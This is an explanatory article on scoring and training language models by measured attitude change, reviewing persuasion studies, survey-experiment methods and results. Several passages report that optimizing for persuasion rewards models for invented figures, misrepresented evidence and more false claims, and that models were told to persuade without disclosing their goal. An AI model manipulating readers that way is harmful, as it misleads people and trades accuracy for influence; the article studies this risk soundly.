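# Training and testing language models on how far their text changes readers' attitudes

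## What it means to score a text by its effect on readers

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. One way to grade its output is to measure how far a text moves readers' stated attitudes. Suppose a town is considering free buses, and a reader rates the proposal 40 on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). She chats for ten minutes with a model instructed to argue for free buses, then rates the proposal again, this time at 52. The experimenters give the model a score of 12, the change in her rating. They would give it the same score if it had quoted a wrong figure or if free buses would harm the town.

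In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had UK adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models, and asked for their agreement on a 0–100 scale before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. For a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the effect was 11.76 *percentage points* (pp), where one point is one step on the scale. That number is an *average treatment effect*, the mean outcome of people who had the conversation minus the mean outcome of comparable people who did not. The subtraction removes changes that the model didn't cause, since some people may drift a few points merely from thinking about a question twice.

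The *reader* is the person whose attitude a study measures, even if that person converses with the model instead of reading a finished text. *Attitude change* is the difference between what the reader says they think before and after reading or conversing. The *assigned stance* is the position that the experimenter tells the model to argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues balanced their issues politically, so the same model might argue a left-wing position in one conversation and a right-wing one in the next. An *effect-defined objective* is a target that scores a text by the change it causes in readers, not by any property of the text.

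Well before language models arrived, communication scholars disagreed over whether to define the features of messages by their effects or by their content. O'Keefe (2003) urged persuasion researchers to define them by content. If a "strong argument" means one that changes minds, the finding that strong arguments change minds is true by definition and explains nothing. This may not matter to someone who only wants a text that changes attitudes, but explaining why it does so requires counting or classifying something in the text. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in one conversation.

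### Attitudes and beliefs

Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion*, define an attitude as an evaluation of something, such as a product, a person, a group or an abstract idea. They define a belief as a subjective probability that an object has some attribute or relation to something else. "Free buses are a good idea" expresses an attitude, while "Free buses would cut car traffic" expresses a belief, which a year of traffic counts could show to be wrong. *Belief change* is the right term when the question is whether something is true.

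The two hang together, and a formula that Albarracín and colleagues take from earlier work on belief gives a rough idea of how. Let C be a conclusion and A a reason for it. A consistent reader's probability for C should then be

P(C) = P(A) × P(C if A) + P(not A) × P(C if not A).

Suppose a model argues that free buses would be worth their cost because they would cut traffic. The reader thinks there is a 30% chance that they would cut traffic. She gives the scheme a 70% chance of being worth it if traffic falls and a 20% chance if it doesn't, so her overall estimate is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 35%. If the model convinces her that a fall in traffic is 60% likely, her estimate rises to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%. This 15-point gain doesn't depend on whether free buses really do cut traffic. A true report from another town and an invented one would earn the same 15 points if she accepted them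 equally. The formula simplifies how people reason, since their estimates for a combination of features often don't follow from their estimates for each one, but it shows how a score based on readers' attitudes can leave out accuracy.

A score for attitude change also leaves out what readers do. The reader who went from 40 to 52 on free buses may be no more likely than before to attend the council meeting. Albarracín and colleagues report an average correlation of .52 between attitudes and behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, so people who favour something are reasonably likely to act on it. But the texts that change attitudes most are not necessarily the ones that move people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on behaviour.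 In one of its experiments, supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for changing behaviour, which included signing a petition.

### One text, scored three ways

Measured attitude change is easy to confuse with two other targets: people's opinion of how persuasive a text is, and the quality of its argument. Take this short text:

> Make the buses free. The next town did it last year and the number of passengers rose by a third. Everyone there loves it.

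To score a text by **attitude change**, an experimenter shows it to a few hundred people and shows something unrelated to a few hundred others. Both groups then rate the proposal that the text discusses. If the average rating is 54 among those who read the text and 50 among the others, the text scores 4.

To score the **perceived persuasiveness** of a text about free buses, the experimenter asks a panel how convincing it is. The panel might well give it 6 out of 7 because it is brisk and includes a number, even if no panel member's view of free buses changes. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, defining persuasiveness as the difference between a reader's position before and after reading, rather than a rating of whether the text is convincing.

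An **argument-quality standard** scores a text on whether its reasons are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, regardless of who reads them or how they react. The passenger figure here is relevant, but it has no source, and one year's data from one town is weak support for a policy whose cost the text never mentions. "Everyone there loves it" is hardly acceptable as it stands. The text gets a low mark, and would get the same mark if it moved readers by 40 points.

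Changing "rose by a third" to "doubled" with no basis makes the argument worse. But if readers believe the new claim, the measured change in their attitudes probably increases, and the panel's rating may too.

Panels are much cheaper than experiments, so it would be convenient if their opinions could stand in for measured change. The evidence is mixed. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after correcting for noise in the measures, and concluded that such judgements are useful when campaigners develop messages. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) objects that such correlations cannot show that the two measures rank messages in the same order, because they compare people. Some readers find most things convincing and also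 change their minds easily, and others do neither. That alone produces a positive correlation, even if text A gets better ratings while text B moves more readers. Anyone choosing between A and B needs to know how the texts rank, so the objection seems serious.

### From army films to chatbots

Measuring a message by the opinions it changes goes back to the psychologist Carl Hovland. During the Second World War, he led some fifteen researchers at the US War Department whose main job was to evaluate the Army's training programmes and films for its own troops (Shepard, *Carl Iver Hovland*, 1998). Afterwards he set up a programme at Yale. For more than fifteen years, researchers there varied one factor at a time (the credibility of the source, the order of the arguments, an appeal to fear) and recorded how people's opinions changed. An account from the Social Science Research Council describes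 one such comparison, between two versions of a message that argued for the same side and differed only in whether they included opposing arguments.

One of the Yale experiments cleanly separates a text's effect from its quality. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a history course a booklet of four articles. Each article had two versions, one answering yes to its question and one answering no, and the same version carried a trusted name in some booklets and a distrusted one in others. For example, an article on whether an atomic submarine could yet be built was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some copies and to *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, in others. Hovland and Weiss took the share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article and subtracted the share in which it moved away, which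 gave 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. For the submarine article, the figures were 36.0% and zero.

The students learned about the same amount whichever source the article was attributed to, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of the quiz questions correctly. But among those who did not already agree with an article, 50.0% thought the facts justified its conclusion when the source was a trusted one, and 36.7% when it wasn't. A standard based only on the reasons in the text has to give both copies the same score. The main analysis rests on 61 students from a single course, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, though a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance.

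Hovland's group wanted to understand persuasion. Political campaigns later took up the same kind of experiment in order to pick winners. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaign organisations tested 617 video advertisements on more than 500,000 Americans in 2018 and 2020. Some respondents saw an advertisement and others a placebo, such as a public service video about smoking, and everyone then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. On a 0–100 scale the average advertisement was worth 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. (These don't compare directly with the 11.76 points for GPT-4o, which concern opinions on British policy questions and not votes in American elections.)

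The standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects, a measure of how far they typically lay from the average, was 1.4 points in 2018 and 0.5 and 0.3 points in the two sets of 2020 races. The 2018 figure comes from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects an earlier 1.5. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code each advertisement for features that scholars and consultants believe matter, such as negative tone, new facts and appeals to anger. These features predicted little, and what worked in one election failed in the next. The team's simulations suggest that a campaign might sensibly spend over a tenth of its media budget on testing, which doesn't require knowing why the best advertisement works.

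Researchers began using this design to study language models in about 2023. Among the early studies that Dalmiere and colleagues review, four with 1,788 participants found that messages ChatGPT tailored to the recipient influenced people more than untailored ones. In another, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Comparisons have since become much more demanding. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with random online workers, the top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

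### From a test to a training signal

Developers can use the score to change how a model writes, as well as to test existing texts. A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first set these by training the model to predict enormous amounts of text, then adjust them further so that it writes in a particular way. They can use attitude change in this further training in several ways.

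*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate chosen example texts. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from their own first experiment and trained models to reply in the same way. They used the readers' ratings only to choose these conversations.

A *reward model* is a second model that learns to predict a score for a candidate text, here the attitude a reader will report. It is used mainly because nobody can run an experiment on every draft. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on 56,283 conversations and used it for *best-of-k selection*. At each turn, the system generated k candidate replies (12 or 20) and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This changes which replies reach people without changing the model that writes them. It is close to what the campaigns do with their advertisements, except that a prediction replaces the survey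 and the system chooses many times within one conversation.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces an output and receives a number as its reward, and training then makes outputs more likely the more reward they received. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) based the reward on belief change, calculated as the reader's final belief minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The reader was a *simulated reader*, a language model that plays the person reading the text and reports a belief. It played a juror in historical London trials and gave a probability of conviction between 0 and 1 after each of the prosecutor model's three messages. A prosecutor model that moved the juror from 0.1 to 0.9 received a reward of 0.8, plus any formatting bonus.

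Ratings collected to test a model can later be used to train one. Dalmiere and colleagues used data that the AI company Anthropic had published in 2024, when it was evaluating how persuasive its models were. They subtracted each reader's initial rating from the final one to measure the change. They then paired arguments that supported the same claim but differed by more than 2 on this measure, labelled one the winner and the other the loser, and trained a model to favour winners.

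A flaw in the measure does more harm in training than in testing. In a test, the text about buses with its invented doubling of passengers gets a few more points than it should, and a researcher who reads it can spot the problem and report it. In training, those extra points push the model towards inventing figures in every later conversation, on any subject where readers tend to accept them. Sound reasoning may also earn points. In the courtroom game, Wei and colleagues found that logical appeals and misrepresentations of the evidence were both associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, and the reward had no term to distinguish between them.

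## How attitude change is measured

A score for attitude change can be wrong because readers may answer carelessly, remember what they said ten minutes earlier, or give the answer they think a researcher wants. How much this distorts the result depends on the questions, the comparison group and the timing. Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025) published their materials in enough detail to follow one reader through the study from start to finish.

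### One reader's route through the experiment

The reader signs up on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. She writes a few sentences about what she would change in the world, and GPT-4 screens out people whose answers are incoherent. She also reports her age, education and politics. The software then randomly assigns her one of ten political issues in the earliest conversations, or one of 697 in the later studies.

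A reader answers three questions about an issue, each on a 0–100 scale. One issue was whether the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The questions were whether the reader opposed or supported this policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. Higher answers to the second question mean less support, so the researchers subtract them from 100. If a reader answered 38, 60 and 42, her answers would count as 38, 40 and 42, which average 40. The reversal gives some protection against careless answers, since someone who enters 100 every time averages 67 instead of the 100 that would indicate full support.

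Next she sees her rating again and explains it in writing. She is then randomly assigned to a group. In the first study, 75% of readers had a conversation with a model that tried to persuade them, 5% read a 200-word persuasive message, and 20% went into a control group. Most of the control group also talked to a model, but about a non-political subject. In the later studies, these subjects included dogs, working from home and iPhones, and the control group's share fell to 5%. If talking to a model for a few minutes changes people's ratings in itself, it should do so in both groups, so comparing them cancels out that effect.

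The researchers also randomly assign the participant a model to talk to and one of eight persuasion strategies for it to use. They instruct the model to persuade her of the assigned stance, or to strengthen her agreement if she already holds it, without telling her that this is its goal. The conversation lasts two to ten turns. Immediately afterwards, she answers the same three questions again. The researchers don't tell her until a debriefing at the end that they were testing whether an AI could persuade her.

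### From two ratings to an effect

One reader's attitude change is her rating after minus her rating before, or 12 for the reader who went from 40 to 52 on free buses. The effect of the conversation on her is a different quantity:

effect = her rating after the conversation − the rating she would have given at that moment without it

Nobody can observe the last term, because she cannot both have the conversation and not have it, so her two ratings are consistent with effects of different sizes. She might have gone up to 43 anyway because she thought harder about buses while writing her explanation. In that case, 3 of her 12 points are drift and 9 are the effect. Or 40 might have been a generous first answer and she would have slipped to 38, which makes the effect 14 points.

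Groups get around this problem. Random assignment makes the treatment and control groups alike except for chance, so the control group's final ratings show roughly where the treated readers would have ended up. Differences between the groups are then effects of the treatment plus some random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a methods guide, explains. The simplest estimate of the average treatment effect subtracts the control group's mean final rating from the treatment group's, and ignores the initial ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues use them too, by fitting a regression:

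final rating = constant + effect × (1 if treated, 0 if not) + b × initial rating + error

The number b captures how strongly people's first ratings predict their second ones. The estimated effect works out as

(treated mean − control mean, after) − b × (treated mean − control mean, before)

Suppose the treated readers happen to start at 48 on average and the control readers at 50, and they finish at 58 and 51. Comparing only the final ratings gives an effect of 7. Comparing the average changes, 10 and 1, gives 9, which is the same as setting b to 1. If b is estimated from the data as 0.8, the estimated effect is 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 8.6.

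All three methods are right on average, because random assignment makes either group equally likely to start with higher ratings. They differ in how large the error in a single study is likely to be. Most of the variation in people's final ratings comes from where they started, and researchers can remove it using the initial ratings. To measure how much this helps, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reran six political science experiments on 13,163 US adults. They randomly decided for each person which experiments would ask for the outcome once and which would ask twice. In the three experiments that compared separate groups, asking twice cut the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, by between 31% and 48%. The median cut was 41%, almost as much as tripling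 the number of readers would achieve.

An average also doesn't show how the change is distributed across readers. An average effect of 10 points could mean that every reader moved by 10 points, or that one in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

### The single-message design of 2024

Earlier studies often had readers read one finished text. Dalmiere and colleagues later trained a model on the ratings from one such study, Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness*, published in April 2024. Anthropic's researchers wrote 56 claims about 28 subjects on which few people have firm views, such as space exploration ethics and the moderation of online content. Participants and several generations of Anthropic's Claude models then wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim. Each reader rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated the claim again.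 An argument's score was the average change in rating among three readers.

Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, did about as well as the human writers, with no statistically significant difference between them. The writers were ordinary participants competing for a bonus, not professionals. Newer models outscored older ones of the same class. These comparisons use scores averaged over many arguments.

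Unlike the *Science* study, Anthropic used a control condition in which people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings changed by close to zero, which rules out widespread random clicking. But this control doesn't show how far ratings drift on a question like whether governments should regulate AI companions, where a reader may well think differently after two minutes' reflection. Measuring that drift would require some readers to rate the same claim twice without seeing an argument for it. Drift probably affects all the models' scores about equally, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the absolute amount of change.

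A seven-point scale is also coarse. One step covers a sixth of the range, or about 17 points on a 0–100 scale, so a reader whose view shifts slightly will often choose the same answer as before. Most of the readers moved by one step or not at all.

### How many readers one score takes

To compare two texts, an experimenter gives each to a separate random group and compares the average changes. The number of readers needed per text is

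n = 2 × s² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here s is the standard deviation of individual changes and d is the true difference between the texts' effects. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if the texts are equally effective, the test gives a false positive one time in twenty. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a true difference of size d four times in five.

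Suppose, hypothetically, that individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points and that the texts differ by 2 points. Then n = 2 × 400 × 7.85 ÷ 4, or about 1,570 readers per text. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples this to about 6,280. Even 2 points is large compared with the differences in the campaign experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, where the standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was between 0.3 and 1.4 points.

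Picking the better text takes fewer readers than showing that the difference is statistically significant. The table is based on the same assumptions, plus the assumption that the averages are normally distributed.

| Readers per text | Typical chance error in the difference | How often the better text scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3 points | 53% |
| 3 | 16.3 points | 55% |
| 100 | 2.8 points | 76% |
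| 400 | 1.4 points | 92% |
| 1,570 | 0.7 points | over 99% |

With three readers per text, choosing the text with the higher score is barely better than choosing at random. The problem gets worse when someone scores many texts and keeps the one with the highest score. Among 100 equally effective texts with three readers each, the top score would be about 29 points too high on average, by chance alone.

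Scoring every text reliably would therefore take a very large number of readers. At 1,570 readers per text, all 76,977 participants in the three studies by Hackenburg and colleagues would be enough for only 49 texts. Conversations are even harder to score, because each one happens once, with one reader, so its effect can't be averaged over a group. Experiments can measure well the average effect of a model or an instruction over thousands of conversations. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the 95% confidence interval for this average was about 11.0 to 12.6 points. Anyone who wants a score for each text has to test a few texts on many readers, accept very noisy scores, or have a model predict the scores from noisy data, which causes other problems in training.

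### Guessing what the researcher wants

Adding readers reduces chance error, but not errors that push every rating the same way. A reader who has just heard nine minutes of argument for free buses and is then asked the same three questions about them can probably guess what the study is about. She may raise her ratings by a few points to be helpful or to seem open-minded. Researchers call this a *demand effect*, and Anthropic said it may have affected its own participants. A control group doesn't remove it, because a control participant who chatted about dogs has no hint that anyone hopes she will favor free buses more.

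Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how much participants in online surveys change their answers to please researchers, which is known as a demand effect. They repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers were trying to show. The effects were no larger among the informed participants, which suggests that they weren't changing their answers to please the researchers. Even offering participants money for answers that matched the researchers' expectations didn't consistently produce demand effects.

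*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, suggests a less reassuring explanation, that the participants may not have been paying enough attention to act on what the researchers told them. If so, the result may not carry over well to persuasive conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues screened their participants for coherent writing, and those in the persuasive conversations stayed for an average of seven turns, though they needed only two to earn the same fee. Participants who are this engaged are better able to work out the study's purpose.

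de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, offer a way to put limits on the problem, which they tried out in seven experiments with around 19,000 participants. The idea is to create demand on purpose and see how far it moves people. A persuasion study could tell some readers that the researchers expect ratings to rise and others that they expect them to fall. If the measured effect is 11 points in one group and 8 in the other, the effect without any demand plausibly lies in between. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), concludes that good design normally deals with the problem and that bounds of this kind work well where doubts remain.

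Demand effects are a smaller worry when comparing two persuasive texts, since both groups of readers get much the same hints about the study's purpose. The exception would be a text that is so openly persuasive that readers can't miss its purpose. That openness alone might raise its score somewhat.

### Anchoring on the first answer

Asking twice may also make readers stick to their first answer, either to look consistent or because they use it as a starting point for the second. This would make effects look too small, the opposite of the bias from demand effects. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared asking twice with asking only afterward in six experiments. They found no significant difference in the estimated effects and advised researchers to ask twice whenever possible.

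Jordan and colleagues had a much larger sample and did find a difference. In one experiment, they told people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the US federal budget, which tends to raise support for aid. Among participants from Prolific, support rose by 11.1 points on a 0–100 scale when they were asked once and by 6.8 when they were asked twice. In another sample the figures were 6.3 and 5.6. Across all six experiments and three samples, asking twice shrank the effects by 20% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, a later version of the paper, also describes the shrinkage as consistent but small.

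Putting more questions between the two ratings made almost no difference to the shrinkage. Memory may still play a part, since participants who correctly reported whether their view had changed showed a 54% shrinkage, while the others showed almost none. Jordan and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison, because the treatment itself affects who reports correctly, which could by itself produce the same pattern.

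The readers in the *Science* study saw their first rating again just before the conversation, so they probably remembered it. If the 20% reduction applied to them, a measured effect of 10 points would have been 12.5 without the anchoring. This estimate is rough because the six experiments used short prompts rather than long conversations, and in one of them the effect in the Prolific sample was 76% larger when people answered twice.

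Asking readers for their attitude both before and after reading is still the better way to rank texts, even if anchoring on the first answer shrinks the measured effects. Suppose it shrinks every effect by a fifth, so that a true difference of 2 points is measured as 1.6. Each text then needs about 2,450 readers instead of 1,570. Asking only after reading avoids the shrinkage, but the experimenter must then compare final ratings, which vary more than changes do. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, each text needs about 3,530 readers.

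### The ends of the scale

A reader who starts at 95 out of 100 can go up by at most 5 points, however good the text. A text for a popular policy will therefore tend to score lower than an equally effective text for an unpopular one. Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate public support for their first set of conversations partly for this reason. Starting points still mattered in their results. Conversations moved readers by 9.4 points on average, and moved those who initially disagreed by 15.2. Some of that gap may reflect how much room people had to move, though people who disagreed may also have heard fewer of the arguments before.

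Scores for texts on different issues are therefore hard to compare. It is safer to compare texts that argue for the same stance, as Dalmiere and colleagues did when they paired winning and losing arguments. Fixing the stance in advance also prevents a model from easily raising its score by arguing for whatever readers currently like least.

### Readers who leave

Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but they can become different if people drop out. For example, if a model's pushy text annoys one reader in twenty enough to quit, those readers' final ratings will be missing, and the remaining ratings will make the model look more persuasive than it was.

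Few people in the *Science* study left before giving a final rating (between 1.7% and 3.5% overall), but the rate differed between conditions. In the first study, 10.6% of the smallest model's readers left, against 3.1% of the control group. In the second, 4.9% of those who talked to GPT-4.5 left, against 1.5% of the control group. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers filled in each missing final rating with the person's initial one, as if nobody who left had changed their mind. The effect of GPT-4.5 in the second study fell from 11.4 points to 10.9, and the main findings held.

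People who leave in irritation may have moved away from the stance, in which case assuming no change overstates the effect. But even if everyone who left the conversation with GPT-4.5 had moved 20 points away from the stance, its effect would still have been roughly 10 points. Dropout on this scale therefore doesn't undermine the finding that such conversations change attitudes. It could more easily change the ranking of two texts whose effects differ by about a point, particularly if one of them makes more people leave.

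### Fading

The second rating comes right after the conversation, when the arguments are fresh. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first study the same questions again a month later. They compared readers who had talked to GPT-4o with the control group at both times, using only people who answered both times.

| What readers had | Effect straight afterwards | Effect after a month | Share remaining |
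|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 points | 3.17 points | 36% |
| Second conversation with GPT-4o | 8.99 points | 3.75 points | 42% |
| 200-word message by GPT-4o | 6.05 points | 3.00 points | 50% |

The remaining effect is some evidence that readers were not only being polite, since politeness towards a study should mostly have worn off by then. Still, well over half of the effect measured immediately after the conversations was gone.

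In a direct comparison, conversation began 2.94 points ahead of the written message, but that lead shrank by 2.84 points over the following month. The confidence interval for the shrinkage is wide, from about 0.5 to 5.2 points, so conversation may have kept a real advantage. Still, a developer who scores texts immediately would clearly prefer conversation, but might find no difference between the formats after a month.

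Measuring attitudes later requires more readers, because differences between texts probably fade along with the effects. If a 2-point difference shrinks to 0.8 points after a month, an experimenter needs about 9,800 readers per text to detect it, even if individual ratings become no more spread out in the meantime. The experimenter also has to persuade all of those readers to come back.

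## What the large persuasion studies found

Hackenburg and colleagues tested which features of a conversational model change attitudes most. Their three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 issues. The models ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B, small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, among the most advanced that spring. Developers have since replaced these models, so the absolute figures describe an older generation. The comparisons between conditions may hold up better, and later experiments with newer models provide a partial check.

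### Model size

The usual measure of a model's scale is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it to predict text, before any training for conversation. By outside estimates, Grok-3 took about 64,000 times as many operations as the smallest model in the study. Across all the models, each tenfold increase went with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The most advanced models averaged 10.6 points. At the fitted rate, a model trained with ten times as many operations would reach about 12.2 points, and one with a hundred times as many would reach about 13.8.

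Size mattered most among models trained the same way. The researchers gave a set of open models, which anyone can download and adjust, identical training for conversation, and the gain was 1.83 points per tenfold increase in size. Companies such as OpenAI and xAI train their own models for conversation in ways they don't disclose, and among those models size made no reliable difference (0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85).

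Later training can substantially change how persuasive a model is. Two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but the one from August 2024 moved readers by 8.62 points and the one from March 2025 by 11.76. In a direct comparison, the newer version led by 3.50 points, slightly more than the fitted line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. It also moved readers more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05), both probably much larger models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which change produced the improvement, or whether the company was aiming for it. Training a model specifically to persuade can also raise its score.

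### Instructions and personalization

The basic strategy, one of eight, was simply to tell the model to be as persuasive as it could. The others came from research on political persuasion. The *information* strategy was to provide facts and evidence. *Moral reframing* means defending a policy in terms of values the reader already holds, for instance by telling a conservative reader that free buses help small shops. *Deep canvassing*, a technique from door-to-door campaigning, relies on listening without judgement and asking about the reader's experiences.

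Telling the model to use information worked best, moving readers by 10.60 points on average, against 8.34 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Weighted across the studies, its advantage over the basic instruction was 2.29 points (1.84 to 2.75), and the runner-up's was 1.37. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction. Both methods may still work well when people use them, since the models may have carried them out badly and nine minutes of typing is a poor substitute for a doorstep conversation.

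Personalization made little difference. The researchers tried three methods: putting the reader's first rating and written explanation into the model's instructions, training models on conversations labelled with details such as readers' age and politics, and giving the same details to a reward model that chose between candidate replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than a point in any of the studies. Earlier, much smaller studies also found tailored ChatGPT messages more persuasive than untailored ones, but the gain seems to be minor.

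One likely reason is that people respond to the same arguments in broadly similar ways, so tailoring adds little. Another is that, in a conversation, the model already tailors its replies to what the reader writes. A reader who writes that free buses would fill up with teenagers will get a reply about teenagers, whether or not the model has been given her age.

### Conversation and the number of claims

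Conversation's immediate lead over a 200-word message, 2.94 points for GPT-4o, was 3.60 points for GPT-4.5, whose message was worth 6.9. Hackenburg and colleagues express these leads as 41% and 52%. (The first is closer to 48% if one simply divides the lead by the 6.1 points that GPT-4o's message was worth.)

The amount of information, rather than the back-and-forth itself, could explain much of the difference, since a nine-minute conversation contains far more text than a 200-word message. To examine this, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Its counts correlated at .87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

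Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use information raised its number of claims per conversation from under 10 to more than 25. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more attitude change (0.23 to 0.38). Information density accounted for 44% of the differences in effect across every combination of model, instruction and training in the study. Among models that companies had themselves trained for conversation, it accounted for 75%.

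These are correlations between conditions, since nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more confident or stay on the subject. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested the effect of facts more directly by measuring belief change in people who believed conspiracy theories. A model told to persuade without using evidence or counterarguments lowered belief by 3.81 points. Another that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered it by 11.62 points, so the facts seem to account for most of the effect.

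But more facts didn't always help. In another condition, the researchers asked the model to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. This halved the number of words it wrote per conversation, from 1,226 to 588, and cut the number of claims by about a third, to 17.7. The effect was still far closer to the full-length version's than to that of the model without facts. The first dozen or so claims may therefore matter much more than the next dozen, which would make 0.30 points per claim only a rough average.

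Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive conditions. Because top scores are partly luck, they chose the conditions with one part of the data and measured their effect with another. Attitudes moved by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and by 26.1 among readers who initially disagreed. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation in these conditions, compared with 5.6 on average, and a larger share of the claims was wrong.

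### Against trained persuaders

The findings above don't show whether a model is more persuasive than a person. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a sceptical essay, summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025. On average, the models and the people were about equally persuasive. Results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message.

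*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 readers. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, none of which is still its developer's latest. In the first three experiments, each reader rated one of ten British policy proposals, chatted by text with either a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell readers whether they were chatting with a person or a model.

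The studies used skilled human persuaders and gave the debaters time and incentives to do well. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the ten proposals by vote and had about eight paid hours for research, and the most persuasive could win £1,000. The tournament winners had beaten more than a thousand other online workers over four rounds. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations.

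| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on readers | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters beat the random workers by a wide margin, so skill and preparation matter. But AI moved readers by about 13 or 14 points, while the highest estimated effect for any individual human was 9.9 points, for one of the coached debaters. Among readers who initially opposed the assigned stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

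Debaters were coached for about eight hours with a tool based on the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, argue with it, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the reader, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were slightly longer and made about 50% more claims. Their effect on readers rose by only 1.0 point, and the interval (−0.5 to 2.5) includes zero.

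Making the AI's replies shorter and slower reduced its persuasiveness much more. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words at a time and waited about 92 seconds before each reply. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal version and tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

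The slow version made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Readers' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable it was or how well understood they felt. This supports the idea that information accounts for much of the persuasive effect. That effect fell by about 0.17 points per lost claim, well below the 0.30 in the earlier study, as one would expect if each additional claim adds less than the one before.

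The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though, because the coached debaters made only about five per conversation and still did as well as the slow AI, which made 12. They may have chosen better claims or used each one more effectively. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't separate the effect of claims from the effect of other things a longer reply can include, such as a worked example or an answer to the reader's second objection.

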